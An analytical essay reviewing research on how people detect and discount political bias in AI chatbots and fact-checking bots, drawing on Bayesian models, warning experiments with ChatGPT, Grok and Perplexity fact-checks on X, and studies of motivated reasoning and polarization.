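Suppose there is a perfectly accurate source and two partisan ones, one on each side, whose only errors come from their slant. Conservatives and liberals have the same correlations as before, 0.2 with the truth and 0.15 with their own side's line. If the partisan sources correlate more than 0.96 with their party lines, people who follow just one source will find the partisan ones too extreme and all choose the accurate one, so they won't disagree. People who follow all three will mix in some of their own side's slant, so they will disagree more. But if the correlation is between 0.6 and 0.96, people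 who follow one source will choose their own side's, and following all three will reduce disagreement.

Someone who asks several chatbots the same question could make the same mistake by giving the most weight to the ones that usually agree with her.

A person who meets a new chatbot can also estimate its bias by comparing it with news sources she already knows. Hu, Kovach and Li (2023), in *Learning News Bias*, show that this works if she is right about the familiar sources' biases. If she is wrong, her error carries over to the new source. In their model, a source reports the truth plus a fixed bias and random noise.

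A Republican might believe that Fox News, CNN and his own private sources are each half a unit further left than they really are. He would see Fox as less conservative than it is, CNN as more liberal, and his private sources as nearly neutral. If all three are equally precise, and the noise in each has the same variance as the truth, each has a weight of 1/4 in the formula of Hu and colleagues. A neutral chatbot will then look to him 3 × 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.375 units left of centre. Watching the chatbot for longer makes him surer of this figure but doesn't correct it, because the error comes entirely from his beliefs about the familiar sources.

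### Outcomes that both sides accept

A better way to test an AI for bias is to check its corrections against outcomes that both sides accept. The 40 settled posts at the start of this section showed how often the chatbot denied true Republican posts, which a million disputed flags could not show. A senator's attendance record can be used for such a test, but an election result may not work if one side believes the count was fraudulent.

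The smaller the bias, the more settled claims a reader needs to rule it out. If a chatbot is fair, she typically needs about 34 true posts from the side it is suspected of disfavoring to reach odds of 20 to 1 against a b of 0.15. She needs almost 200 to rule out a b of 0.05, which still matters because it roughly halves the likelihood ratio of a correction. Few people will check 200 settled claims, and the maker may replace the model or edit its instructions before they finish. A chatbot could also be fair on settled questions and biased on open ones.

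Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, tested how well people learn from such feedback. They asked participants to imagine living on an alien planet where, in each round, either a blue policy or a green policy was better. A news station showed how many of its five experts endorsed each policy, and participants rated how confident they were in one or the other. They spent 28 rounds with each of four stations:

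- The helpful station's experts were right 75% of the time.
- The random station's experts were right half the time.
- The opposite station's experts were right only 25% of the time.
- The biased station's experts endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better, and 50% of the time when green was better.

In the first experiment, 123 American adults learned the right answer after every round. They came to follow the helpful station, give little weight to the random one and do the reverse of what the opposite one advised. They had more trouble with the biased station, which favoured blue. When three of its five experts endorse blue, the probability that blue is better is only 0.19, because a station with that bias would normally produce more endorsements. On average, participants were almost undecided. The same three endorsements from the helpful station would justify 0.75, so they had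 made some allowance for the bias, but far too little. Most participants showed no clear sign of having noticed the bias.

In Young and de-Wit's terms, each expert at the biased station had a b of 0.4, at least twice the 0.05 to 0.2 estimated for mainstream American chatbots. Most people missed the bias even after 28 rounds of perfect feedback, partly because they had to track two error rates, one for when blue was better and one for when green was. Users of a real chatbot face the same task when they try to compare its mistakes about each party.

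A second experiment, with 111 people, replaced the right answers with the opinions of five independent experts, each right 75% of the time. On average, participants no longer detectably corrected for the bias. They also did worse than chance with the opposite station in the first half of its rounds, because they began by assuming that stations were helpful. Yet an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have done almost as well with this noisier feedback as with the right answers, so participants failed to use information that the feedback contained.

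Schulz and colleagues used an imaginary planet to keep political loyalties out of the task. Their participants erred mainly by trusting a slanted source too much. Someone who already suspects an AI company may instead trust its AI too little, but will find it just as hard to measure the AI's bias from everyday use.

### A checker whose maker leans the other way

A second AI with the opposite bias can also break the tie, without settled outcomes. Suppose that 14.1% of each party's posts are false, as in the table's fourth row. An AI with a b of 0.15 against Democrats would then flag 15% of Republican posts and 30% of Democratic ones, the reverse of the first AI's record. If it instead flags a larger share of Republican posts than of Democratic ones, the two parties' posts cannot be equally accurate.

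Grok seems a natural test case for left-wing bias because of Musk's politics. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found in *@Grok Is This True?* that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. A conservative who attributes such verdicts to left-wing companies has to explain why Musk's chatbot shows the same pattern.

She has a possible explanation, though, which is that Grok itself leaned left. The verdicts date from February to September 2025, when Musk was complaining that Grok repeated the "legacy media". Most of the evidence that his company's products lean right is more recent. In a test of 100 questions, Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, found that Grok repeated more right-wing falsehoods than left-wing ones, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the reverse. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) found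 that nine in ten of Grokipedia's biographies of Republican politicians had a more conservative slant than Wikipedia's, compared with about half of its biographies of Democrats. Neither result shows which way Grok's verdicts leaned a year earlier.

The posts were not a random sample either, because users from both parties were more likely to request checks on Republican posts. If users chose the most doubtful Republican posts but a broader mix of Democratic ones, a fair AI would reject a larger share of the Republican posts it checked, even if both parties posted falsehoods equally often. The gap would then come from which posts users chose, not from AI bias or from Republicans being less accurate.

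The more likely a suspicious reader thinks it is that Grok leaned left too, the less its verdicts should change her mind. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.8 to the explanation that other AIs are biased and the checked posts from both parties are equally accurate, and 0.2 to the explanation that the AIs are fair and the Republican posts are less accurate. If the second explanation is right, she expects Grok to reject more Republican posts with probability 0.95. If the first is right, she expects this only if Grok also leans left. If she gives that a probability of 0.5, which is reasonable for 2025, seeing Grok reject more Republican posts lowers her belief in the first explanation only from 0.80 to 0.68. If she had good evidence that Grok leaned right, and put the probability at 0.1, her belief would fall to 0.30.

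## What happens in experiments when people think the AI is partisan?

Few users will check 200 settled claims to find out whether a chatbot is biased. Most form an opinion from a news story, a warning or the name of the company's owner, and then decide whether to believe the chatbot's next correction. In some of the experiments so far, people who had just read that an AI favours the other party changed their minds less than they otherwise would have, but still by most of the usual amount. In others, a visible political slant made almost no difference.

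### A warning before the conversation

DiGiuseppe and Robison ran the most direct test, in December 2025 and January 2026. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists:

- The federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household would.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
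- Every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for citizens.
- Trade deficits close factories and send jobs abroad.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation, and anyone who switched to the opposing statement counted as a 0.

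Just before the conversation, a control group saw a blank waiting screen. A second group read that AI systems can be biased and that companies try to reduce this, without saying which way the bias runs. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. Republicans read about progressive websites and academic sources, and Democrats read about cable news and conservative websites. The fourth group read a stronger version that added facts about Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

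Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the weaker partisan warning, and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the weaker one reduced it by 23%. The share of participants who completely abandoned the belief was 34.4% in the control group and 22.1% after the stronger warning. The warning about bias in no particular direction had no detectable effect.

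The facts about Altman added little. The gap between the two partisan warnings is well within the margin of error, and the stronger one also stated more flatly that the training data slants the answers. Participants seem to have cared as much about slanted data alone as about slanted data plus a partisan boss.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant differences in the warnings' effects between Democrats and Republicans, between strong and weak partisans, or between people with high and low trust in AI. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warnings raised this suspicion in both parties, and the difference between them was no longer significant among people who were warned.

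These results cannot show whether the average loss of 28% came from a few people who dismissed the AI or from many who discounted it slightly. If 28% of the warned participants had ignored ChatGPT altogether and the rest had responded like the control group, the average loss would also be 28%, and about 24.8% of participants would have abandoned their belief. That is too close to the observed 22.1% to rule out this explanation.

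The transcripts show that few warned participants disengaged. Those who read the stronger warning wrote and argued more, and were not noticeably more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret the arguing as a sign of motivated reasoning, though a careful person told that a source is slanted might also ask it harder questions. Participants who read the stronger warning were also less willing to let ChatGPT challenge their opinions again, so a warning could reduce both how many corrections people hear and how much they believe them.

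### Fact-checkers with a visible slant

DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that the AI was biased. In two experiments by He and colleagues, who built one left-wing and one right-wing fact-checking bot, participants were left to work out the bias themselves. In the first, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, checked four with each bot, and rated them again. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight.

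Participants saw examples of the news outlets that each bot relied on, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Breitbart and Fox News for the other. The bots also marked left-leaning sources in blue and right-leaning ones in red. Participants were not told that the bots were slanted, but most recognised it. The average changes in trust show that they still followed the bots' verdicts.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
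|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot says "true" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot says "false" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot says "false" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot says "true" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A mistaken correction lowered trust in a headline at least as much as an accurate one, probably because participants had trusted the true headlines more to begin with, so their trust could drop further. Nobody rated the headlines twice without using a bot, so some of the change may come from being asked again. But that could hardly explain why trust rose when the bot called a headline true and fell when it called one false.

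It was reasonable to give weight to these verdicts. The left-wing bot labelled about 90% of headlines correctly, and the right-wing bot between 80% and 91%, depending on the experiment and on whether the headline was true. Because the headlines were balanced for truth and political leaning, these error rates mean b was at most about 0.2 for the left-wing bot and 0.35 for the right-wing one. The researchers also required both bots to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, which helped limit the effect of their slant on the verdicts.

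Political distance between participant and bot mattered only in the first experiment, and only when a bot correctly confirmed a headline that favoured the other side. Trust then rose less if the participant thought the bot was on that side too than if the bot seemed moderate. A conservative's trust, for example, would rise less when a left-wing bot confirmed good news for Democrats. Under Young and de-Wit's model, this discount is justified because a biased bot would have confirmed the headline whether or not it was true.

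The model also implies that a conservative should discount a left-wing bot's *denial* of good news for Republicans. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines. But the discount should appear only when an opposing bot rejects a headline that favors the participant's side. Those cases are a small part of the data, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect.

Distrust had a much clearer influence on which bot people used. In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals and three quarters of moderates chose the left-wing bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-wing one. Someone who would have believed an opposing bot's corrections may therefore never see them. Experiments that assign people a chatbot can't detect this effect.

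### Grok and Perplexity on X

The same sorting appears on X, where users can ask Grok or Perplexity to check a post. Renault and colleagues counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to the two bots between February and September 2025, 7.6% of all interactions with them. Most were about politics, economics and current events. A later version of their paper, cited by Wack and Warren, gives the total as 1,555,275.

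Some of these requests were jokes or taunts. Wack and Warren classed 24.4% of requests to Grok in their own sample from early 2026 as rhetorical or containing no question. Even so, AI checks now far outnumber crowdsourced ones. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post in that sample with a displayed Community Note.

Grok may also have drawn people away from Community Notes. The news site Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the programme's activity in the three months before Grok joined X to project its activity over the next three. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection, though other changes on X could have contributed.

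People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Both bots answer on X, so the platform's overall mix of users cannot explain the difference. Republicans and Democrats seem to prefer different fact-checkers, although habit and convenience may matter as well as trust.

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, but on 13.6% one rated the post "true" and the other rated it "false". At least one bot must be wrong in each of those conflicts, so their average error rate on these posts was at least 6.8%, slightly worse than the 5% assumed in the worked examples. But posts that people ask both bots about are probably harder than most.

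Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok that programmers use agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their rate of agreement was not significantly different from the rate among the fact-checkers themselves.

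Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to test whether naming the bot behind a fact-check affects belief. Reading AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

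Musk is probably the reason, since most Americans who follow politics know which side he is on and Perplexity's owners are much less famous. If so, participants were using the owner's politics to estimate the chatbot's bias. Like donations, the owner's politics are some evidence, but not strong evidence about any particular verdict.

### AI labels without a company's name

Results are mostly more favourable when a fact-check comes from "AI" in general, with no maker to distrust. Hegemann tested 1,450 Republicans in September 2025 for *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*. They scrolled through an imitation of Facebook with 17 posts, 12 of which endorsed misleading statements that Trump had really made. Each post carried either no label or a fact-check attributed to fact-checkers, other users or AI.

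Participants liked, shared or commented on 57.5% of the misleading posts that had no label. An AI label reduced that share by 2.3 percentage points, and a label from other users reduced it by 2.1 points. A label from fact-checkers reduced it by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

These figures leave out 241 participants who never engaged with any post. When Hegemann included them, the fact-checkers' labels had a significant effect of 1.5 points, though AI still had a larger effect of 2.8 points. The evidence that Republicans responded more to AI than to fact-checkers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ignored fact-checkers. All the effects are small, and they are effects on engagement rather than belief, which can differ because a loyal supporter may like a post he knows is wrong.

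Hegemann suggests in a summary of the research, *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers and other users. That fits Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people attribute fewer ulterior motives to AI, but Hegemann did not ask participants how biased they thought each source was.

Older experiments found less enthusiasm for AI among conservatives. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles, with a total of 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the news outlet's reputation. Hegemann also cites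 a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more willing to share false posts.

Most of this older work predates ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed once chatbots became familiar. The comparisons also differ, because Hegemann studied only Republicans and only posts supporting Trump. A Republican who suspects professional fact-checkers of hostility to Trump has a reason to prefer an AI's judgement on those posts, but that reason would not apply to a story about vaccines.

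Merely knowing that AI was involved in a fact-check seems to do little to weaken its effect. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, who read fact-checks described as either human-written or AI-assisted. The checks helped readers tell true claims from false ones under both descriptions.

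A 2024 study by Martel and Rand, cited by Hegemann and by He and colleagues, found that fact-checkers' warning labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. The study concerned human fact-checkers, but suspicion of an AI should likewise reduce a correction's weight without removing it.

Goel, Bergeron and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Influence?*, made a bigger change to the AI's supposed identity. They recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Everyone who had a conversation talked to GPT-4o, but some thought they were talking to an expert on the topic, others thought they were talking to a fellow participant who disagreed with them, and the rest knew it was ChatGPT.

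All three versions made people less certain of their belief, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate alternative. The supposed expert reduced certainty significantly more than the supposed fellow participant did, but ChatGPT under its own name did not reduce it significantly more than the fellow participant. The effect of the ChatGPT version also did not depend on how objective or knowledgeable participants thought AI was.

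This last result seems to conflict with the 28% loss that DiGiuseppe and Robison found. They point out, though, that Goel and colleagues measured people's existing opinions about AI and did not try to change them. People who consider AI objective may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect how easily they change their minds, such as how strongly they hold political beliefs, which could hide an effect of distrust.

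### Why the results differ

What participants knew about the AI's bias probably matters most. A list of news outlets shows a bot's lean, but not whether that lean affects its answers. Participants who saw the partisan warnings were also told that the lean might affect the answers they were about to read.

Whether the AI gave a verdict or held a conversation explains less than one might expect. The 28% loss came from a conversation, while a visible slant hardly mattered for bots that began every answer with a verdict. Suspicion should have mattered more for verdicts, because a bare verdict gives the listener little to judge besides its source, while a conversation also offers arguments. But those bots also gave explanations and sources, so the two formats partly overlapped.

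The topics also differed. He and colleagues used headlines from the previous six months, and participants probably knew little about many of them. People may have held and defended their beliefs about rent control and immigration for years. If people are very sure of a belief, an AI's denial should make them more suspicious of the AI, and a warning gives them a ready explanation for the denial. "Trade deficits are bad" is also partly a value judgement, and people who distrust economists could reject the correction without suspecting the AI.

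Some of the variation comes from the models' accuracy. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested an early ChatGPT that could not search the web and labelled only 15% of true headlines as true. Its fact-checks did not help participants tell true headlines from false ones overall. He and colleagues suggest that their bots did better partly because they could search for recent news, and partly because participants could question them, whereas DeVerna and colleagues showed screenshots. A study with a weak model may therefore find that people learn little from an AI for reasons unrelated to politics.

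The maker's name matters as well. The label "AI" in Hegemann's experiment did not point participants to Musk or Altman, but participants who saw Grok's name could draw on years of news about its owner. So results for anonymous AI labels probably overstate how readily people accept corrections from a well-known company's chatbot.

### How large a discount the formula would justify

We can convert the 28% loss of persuasion into a rough value for b. In the worked example, a reader with a prior of 0.7 and no suspicion should lower her belief by 0.59 after a correction. If she lowers it by 28% less than that, she is acting as if b were 0.11 and any bias certainly ran against the claim. The ends of the confidence interval, 16% and 40%, correspond to values of b of 0.06 and 0.18.

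The control group was probably somewhat suspicious already. If its members started with b at 0.1, the stronger warning would have had to raise b to about 0.22 to justify the extra discount.

These suspicions are modest and close to the range of 0.05 to 0.2 that the evidence supports for mainstream American chatbots. People who saw the stronger warning were told as fact that slanted training data shapes ChatGPT's answers, but they were not told how often this happens or that it leads to factual errors. So the size of the average discount was not obviously unreasonable.

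The conversion treats a scale of agreement as a scale of probability and assumes that participants relied entirely on ChatGPT's word. The second assumption is doubtful, because ChatGPT did no better in the experiment by Goel and colleagues than a supposed stranger using the same arguments. If half of the change in the control group came from arguments that participants could judge for themselves, and the warning affected only the other half, ChatGPT's word would have lost 56% of its effect, which corresponds to a b of about 0.29.

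It is less clear that people discounted the right corrections. Suppose a Democrat believes that tax cuts pay for themselves, reads a warning that ChatGPT leans right, and then gets a correction from ChatGPT. A right-wing AI would have agreed with her, so the supposed bias cannot explain the correction, and a is 0. The warning should not have made the correction less persuasive. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the warnings' effects persisted whether or not a participant's mistaken belief matched her party's position.

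If that result holds, participants treated a partisan AI as generally unreliable and ignored the direction of its bias. Young and de-Wit's participants, who judged fictional politics, paid close attention to the direction of bias.

But the test is imperfect because DiGiuseppe and Robison counted Republicans who worry about trade deficits or favour buying American as disagreeing with their party, although Trump holds both views. When a supposedly left-leaning AI corrects those Republicans, bias could well explain the correction. Using only the other four beliefs would be a cleaner test, though with fewer participants.

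The result for the warning about undirected bias is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the warning led participants to put b at 0.11 with no idea of the direction, so that a was 0.5. Under the formula, a 16% loss of persuasion would then be justified. The observed loss was about 2%, but the margin of error runs from a 12% gain to a 17% loss, so a 16% loss is just compatible with the data. The warning was also reassuring about the companies' efforts to reduce bias, so it may not have made anyone more suspicious.

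Under the formula, Democrats and Republicans can justifiably give Grok's corrections different weight, but the difference should depend on the claim. Suppose a Democrat puts b for Grok at 0.3 and thinks there is an 80% chance that any bias favours Republicans. She should use a likelihood ratio of 3.3 when Grok denies a claim that would hurt Republicans, and 7.6 when it denies one that would hurt Democrats. A Democrat who gives Grok equally little weight in both cases is ignoring the direction of the bias, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants may have done.

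### Beliefs the experiments did not measure

None of these experiments measured the likelihood ratio implied by each participant's beliefs. To do that, the researchers would have had to ask participants how likely they thought the AI was to reject the claim if it was true, and how likely if it was false. Without those answers, the average discount can look reasonable even if some participants discount far too much and others far too little.

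The available measures of suspicion are poor substitutes for asking participants how often they expected an AI's political lean to decide its verdict. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked whether ChatGPT had a strong or weak bias to the left or right, and He and colleagues asked participants to place each bot on a political scale. Both questions measure only how participants thought the AI leaned.

Participants also answered these questions after the AI had corrected them, so the correction itself may have made them more suspicious. If it did, using that suspicion to judge how much they discounted the correction would make an excessive discount look justified.

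Wack and Warren came closer to measuring a relevant expectation when they asked 1,000 American adults in September 2026 what share of the claims Grok checks it declares true. The median answer was between 45% and 54%, which matches the roughly even split in Grok's verdicts. But the question did not separate claims that help Republicans from claims that help Democrats, so the answers cannot show how much partisan bias people expect.

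## How can rational discounting be told from motivated reasoning?

Two readers each give the post about the senator a 0.7 probability of being true, and both drop to 0.60 after the chatbot denies it. The first is discounting the denial rationally, because she thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot is biased against such posts, which gives the denial a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 for her. The second has no doubts about the chatbot and should have dropped to 0.11, but he dislikes the senator and doesn't want to give up the story. He is engaged in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Someone who saw only the readers' beliefs before and after the correction could not tell which of them was reasoning rationally.

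### Why the same behaviour fits both explanations

People who disagree about which sources are credible can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, even if they all want only to be accurate. Their disagreement can therefore look like motivated reasoning, a problem political scientists call observational equivalence. Burdea, Minozzi and Woon's *Fact Polarization* lists several papers that raise this problem against research on motivated reasoning, including a 2019 paper on climate change by James Druckman and Mary McGrath.

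Someone who thinks a chatbot is biased against her side should, by the bias formula, accept its welcome verdicts and resist its unwelcome ones, so this pattern alone does not show motivated reasoning. If the chatbot had confirmed the post, the suspicious reader should have given the confirmation its full ratio of 19, since the suspected bias could not explain it.

Rational discounting and motivated reasoning lead to different responses when a correction is unwelcome but goes against the suspected bias. Suppose a Republican thinks that any bias in Grok favours Republicans, and Grok tells him that a flattering claim about a Republican senator is false. He should give that correction full weight, and if he discounts it, suspected bias cannot be his reason.

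In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, which came close to this test, the warnings seem to have weakened even corrections that went against the suspected bias. But party loyalty doesn't explain that result well either, since it should have made people defend their own party's beliefs most strongly.

In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree that a proper test requires the experimenter to change what people want to believe. Merola argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly.

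### Messages that carry no information

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, took a different approach and removed the information instead. In Thaler's model, a motivated reasoner acts as if she had received an extra signal in favour of the conclusion she likes:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + motive.

A Bayesian's motives do not affect how they update their beliefs. When someone responds to an ordinary correction, a researcher knows neither the likelihood ratio the person assigns to it nor their motive, so either could explain the change in belief. Thaler designed messages whose likelihood ratio had to be 1, which would give a Bayesian no reason to change their belief.

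Participants first guessed the answer to a factual question, such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, choosing a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A message then told them either that the true answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. The message came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the truthful one. Participants considered "greater" and "less" equally likely to be true, so neither message gave them any reason to trust its source more.

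The main analysis covered 897 Americans who preferred one party to the other. They thought a message was about 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful if it suited their party, even though accurate estimates improved their chance of a cash bonus. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. A second experiment a year later confirmed the results.

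Thaler considered whether suspected bias could explain the gap. Some participants might have ignored the instructions and taken "fake news" to mean news slanted against their party. They would then have learned more from friendly messages than from hostile ones they trusted equally, and changed their guesses accordingly. Thaler found no significant sign of this but could not rule out that a few people read the term this way. Participants might also have guessed hastily and moved towards their party's answer once they thought again. They spent no longer on friendly messages than on hostile ones, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

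The effect is real but small. In this design, trusting a message is the same as believing it, so we can express the motive as a likelihood ratio. Compared with messages on neutral topics, a friendly message gained about as much trust as evidence with a ratio of 1.2 would justify, and a hostile message lost about as much. A motive of that strength would reduce the ratio of a trusted chatbot's correction from 19 to about 16, and a reader who began at 0.7 would end at 0.13 instead of 0.11. A 10% suspicion of bias against the claim would reduce the ratio from 19 to 6.6. Motives may be stronger when people defend a belief they have held for years than when they answer a quiz.

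### Changing the order of the evidence

Real political information rarely comes from a source known to always lie or never lie. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, therefore devised a test that works with ordinary information. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian who learns two things ends with the same belief whichever she learns first.

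In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, 1,500 Americans considered six real state ballot measures. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present it as backed by Democrats or by Republicans. Participants also read a short argument for or against it. If party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, an endorsement should have more effect when they see it before the argument than after.

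An endorsement from the participant's own party raised support by about 12 points compared with one from the other party. Participants also found arguments more persuasive when they already agreed with them. Researchers often treat both patterns as signs of motivated reasoning, but someone who sincerely thinks her party is usually right would show them too. Seeing the endorsement first made no detectable difference, and the data ruled out an extra effect of much more than one point.

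The second experiment had another 1,500 participants and no party endorsements. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to write an argument for or against each measure, with a bonus for being persuasive. Arguing for a measure rather than against it raised support by 7.1 points if people learned their side after reading the information, and by 11.8 points if they learned it before. Knowing their side in advance apparently changed how they read the information. This partly meets Merola's demand, although participants were motivated to win an argument rather than to protect a party.

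The ballot measures had little partisan history, so the first experiment may understate the effect of party loyalty on an issue like abortion. The test also cannot detect a motive that affects only a person's prior. Little and Nunnari think almost no design could, because such a person responds to new evidence exactly as someone who came to the same prior honestly would.

An AI version of the experiment would give everyone the same correction from Grok, mentioning Musk to half of them beforehand and to the rest afterward. If people are only using his politics to estimate b, the order should not matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave all their warnings before the conversation with ChatGPT. Moving some of the warnings to the end would not be enough to test this, because participants who were warned beforehand argued more and so got different replies.

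### Counting one correction twice

Some ways of reasoning are mistaken whatever a person's motives or starting beliefs. Double counting evidence is one of them. In the earlier example of two groups, the chatbot's denial raises the believers' suspicion to 0.65, and they may be tempted to use that figure to weigh the same denial again. The table compares the effect of this mistake on both groups.

| | Believers | Doubters | Gap |
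|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| After using it once | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| After using it twice | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

Double counting barely affects the doubters, because the denial hardly changed their view of the chatbot. But it makes the correction drive the two groups further apart when it should have brought them closer. Believers who repeat the double counting once more would reach a suspicion of 0.89 and a belief of 0.78, almost back where they started. Someone can reason her way out of nearly any correction like this while feeling cautious at each step.

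Lord, Ross and Lepper described a similar error in discussing their death-penalty experiment. They thought it reasonable to judge a new study in the light of past knowledge, but they criticised their participants' readiness "to use evidence already processed in a biased manner" to support the belief that had produced the bias.

A believer's credence of 0.73 doesn't show whether she counted the correction twice or suspected the chatbot with probability 0.65 from the start. Researchers can find out only by asking about her suspicion before she sees the correction.

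*Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) shows how a related error could arise without any motive. Its model is called BIASR, for Bayesian updating with an Independence Approximation and Source Reliability. When a message arrives, a person in the model revises her beliefs about the claim and the source together, as she should. But before the next message, she stores the two beliefs separately and forgets how each depends on the other.

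Pilgrim and colleagues argue that people need some shortcut like this. Tracking how 300 yes-or-no questions depend on one another could require about 10<sup>90</sup> numbers, while storing a separate belief about each requires only 600. In simulations, the shortcut produced several forms of confirmation bias, including polarization and a preference for sources that agree with existing beliefs.

Suppose an official record later proves that the post about the senator was false. The believer suspected the chatbot largely because she thought the post was true, so her suspicion should fall from 0.65 to 0.31. If she has forgotten why she became suspicious, her suspicion will stay at 0.65 and weaken the effect of the next correction too.

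This kind of forgetting does not always protect old beliefs. It can also make a second denial of the same post too persuasive, as the discussion of Radkani and colleagues' simulations showed. Limited memory can even reduce polarization. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues gave 314 Americans the disease-diagnosis task from Jern and colleagues, in which two groups with different priors ought to move apart. The participants' answers best fitted a model in which people consider only two possible explanations at a time, and they polarized less than ideal reasoners would.

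The order of evidence also matters under BIASR, so an order effect alone does not prove that someone has a motive. Little and Nunnari's results are stronger evidence of one, because a similar change of order had an effect only when people had a side to argue.

### Can people predict their own polarization?

Before the believer asks about the post, she knows that a denial would lower her belief to 0.58 and that a confirmation would raise it to 0.99. She gives these two outcomes probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54, and

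0.46 × 0.58 + 0.54 × 0.99 = 0.80,

which is her prior. Her suspicion of the chatbot would rise to 0.65 or fall to zero, and it too averages out at its starting value of 0.30. This is the martingale property: a standard Bayesian's present belief equals the average of the beliefs she expects to have later. If she expected to end up more suspicious on average, she would already have a reason to be more suspicious.

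In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) objects that real people break this rule all the time. When the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard, he had no opinion about a disputed philosophical distinction. Most Oxford students accepted it and most Harvard students did not, so he could predict how his choice would shape his opinion, even though the choice was not evidence about the distinction.

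This is a problem for the models that explain polarization as rational. In the models of Jern and colleagues and of Henderson and Gebharter, a better-informed observer may be able to predict that two people's beliefs will move apart, but the two people themselves cannot. These models can justify an unexpected divergence after a particular piece of evidence, but not a drift that the people expected.

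Dorst gives a numerical version of the argument in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. The example is Nathan, who has no political opinions yet. He assigns a probability of 0.5 to "abortion is wrong" and 0.5 to "guns increase safety". He sees no connection between the two claims, so he also assigns 0.5 to their being both true or both false. But he knows that nearly everyone who takes up politics comes to accept both claims or reject both. On Dorst's assumptions, Nathan should expect his confidence that the claims are both true or both false to rise to at least 0.56 on average.

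Nathan might already suspect a connection, for instance because one party could be right about everything. Dorst's more general proof covers this case. It assumes that Nathan expects his future opinions on the two issues to go together, and doesn't expect to start seeing the claims as more opposed than he does now.

Dorst proposes that people may be responding rationally to ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that a rational person can be unsure how she ought to respond to. Suppose someone is asked whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. If she finds a word, she is certain that it can. If she doesn't, she can't tell whether there is none or she has missed it, so her confidence that there is one should stay near 0.5. Her confidence sometimes rises a lot and otherwise falls a little, so it rises on average, even though looking for a word can only be expected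 to make her more accurate.

The same could happen to someone who checks a chatbot's unwelcome corrections for flaws. A misquoted report is clear evidence against the chatbot, but if she finds nothing wrong, she still wonders whether she missed something. Dorst argues that a person can rationally scrutinise one side more if her background makes its flaws easier to find. Even so, a reader who knows that this habit will make her more suspicious could offset it by checking some welcome verdicts too.

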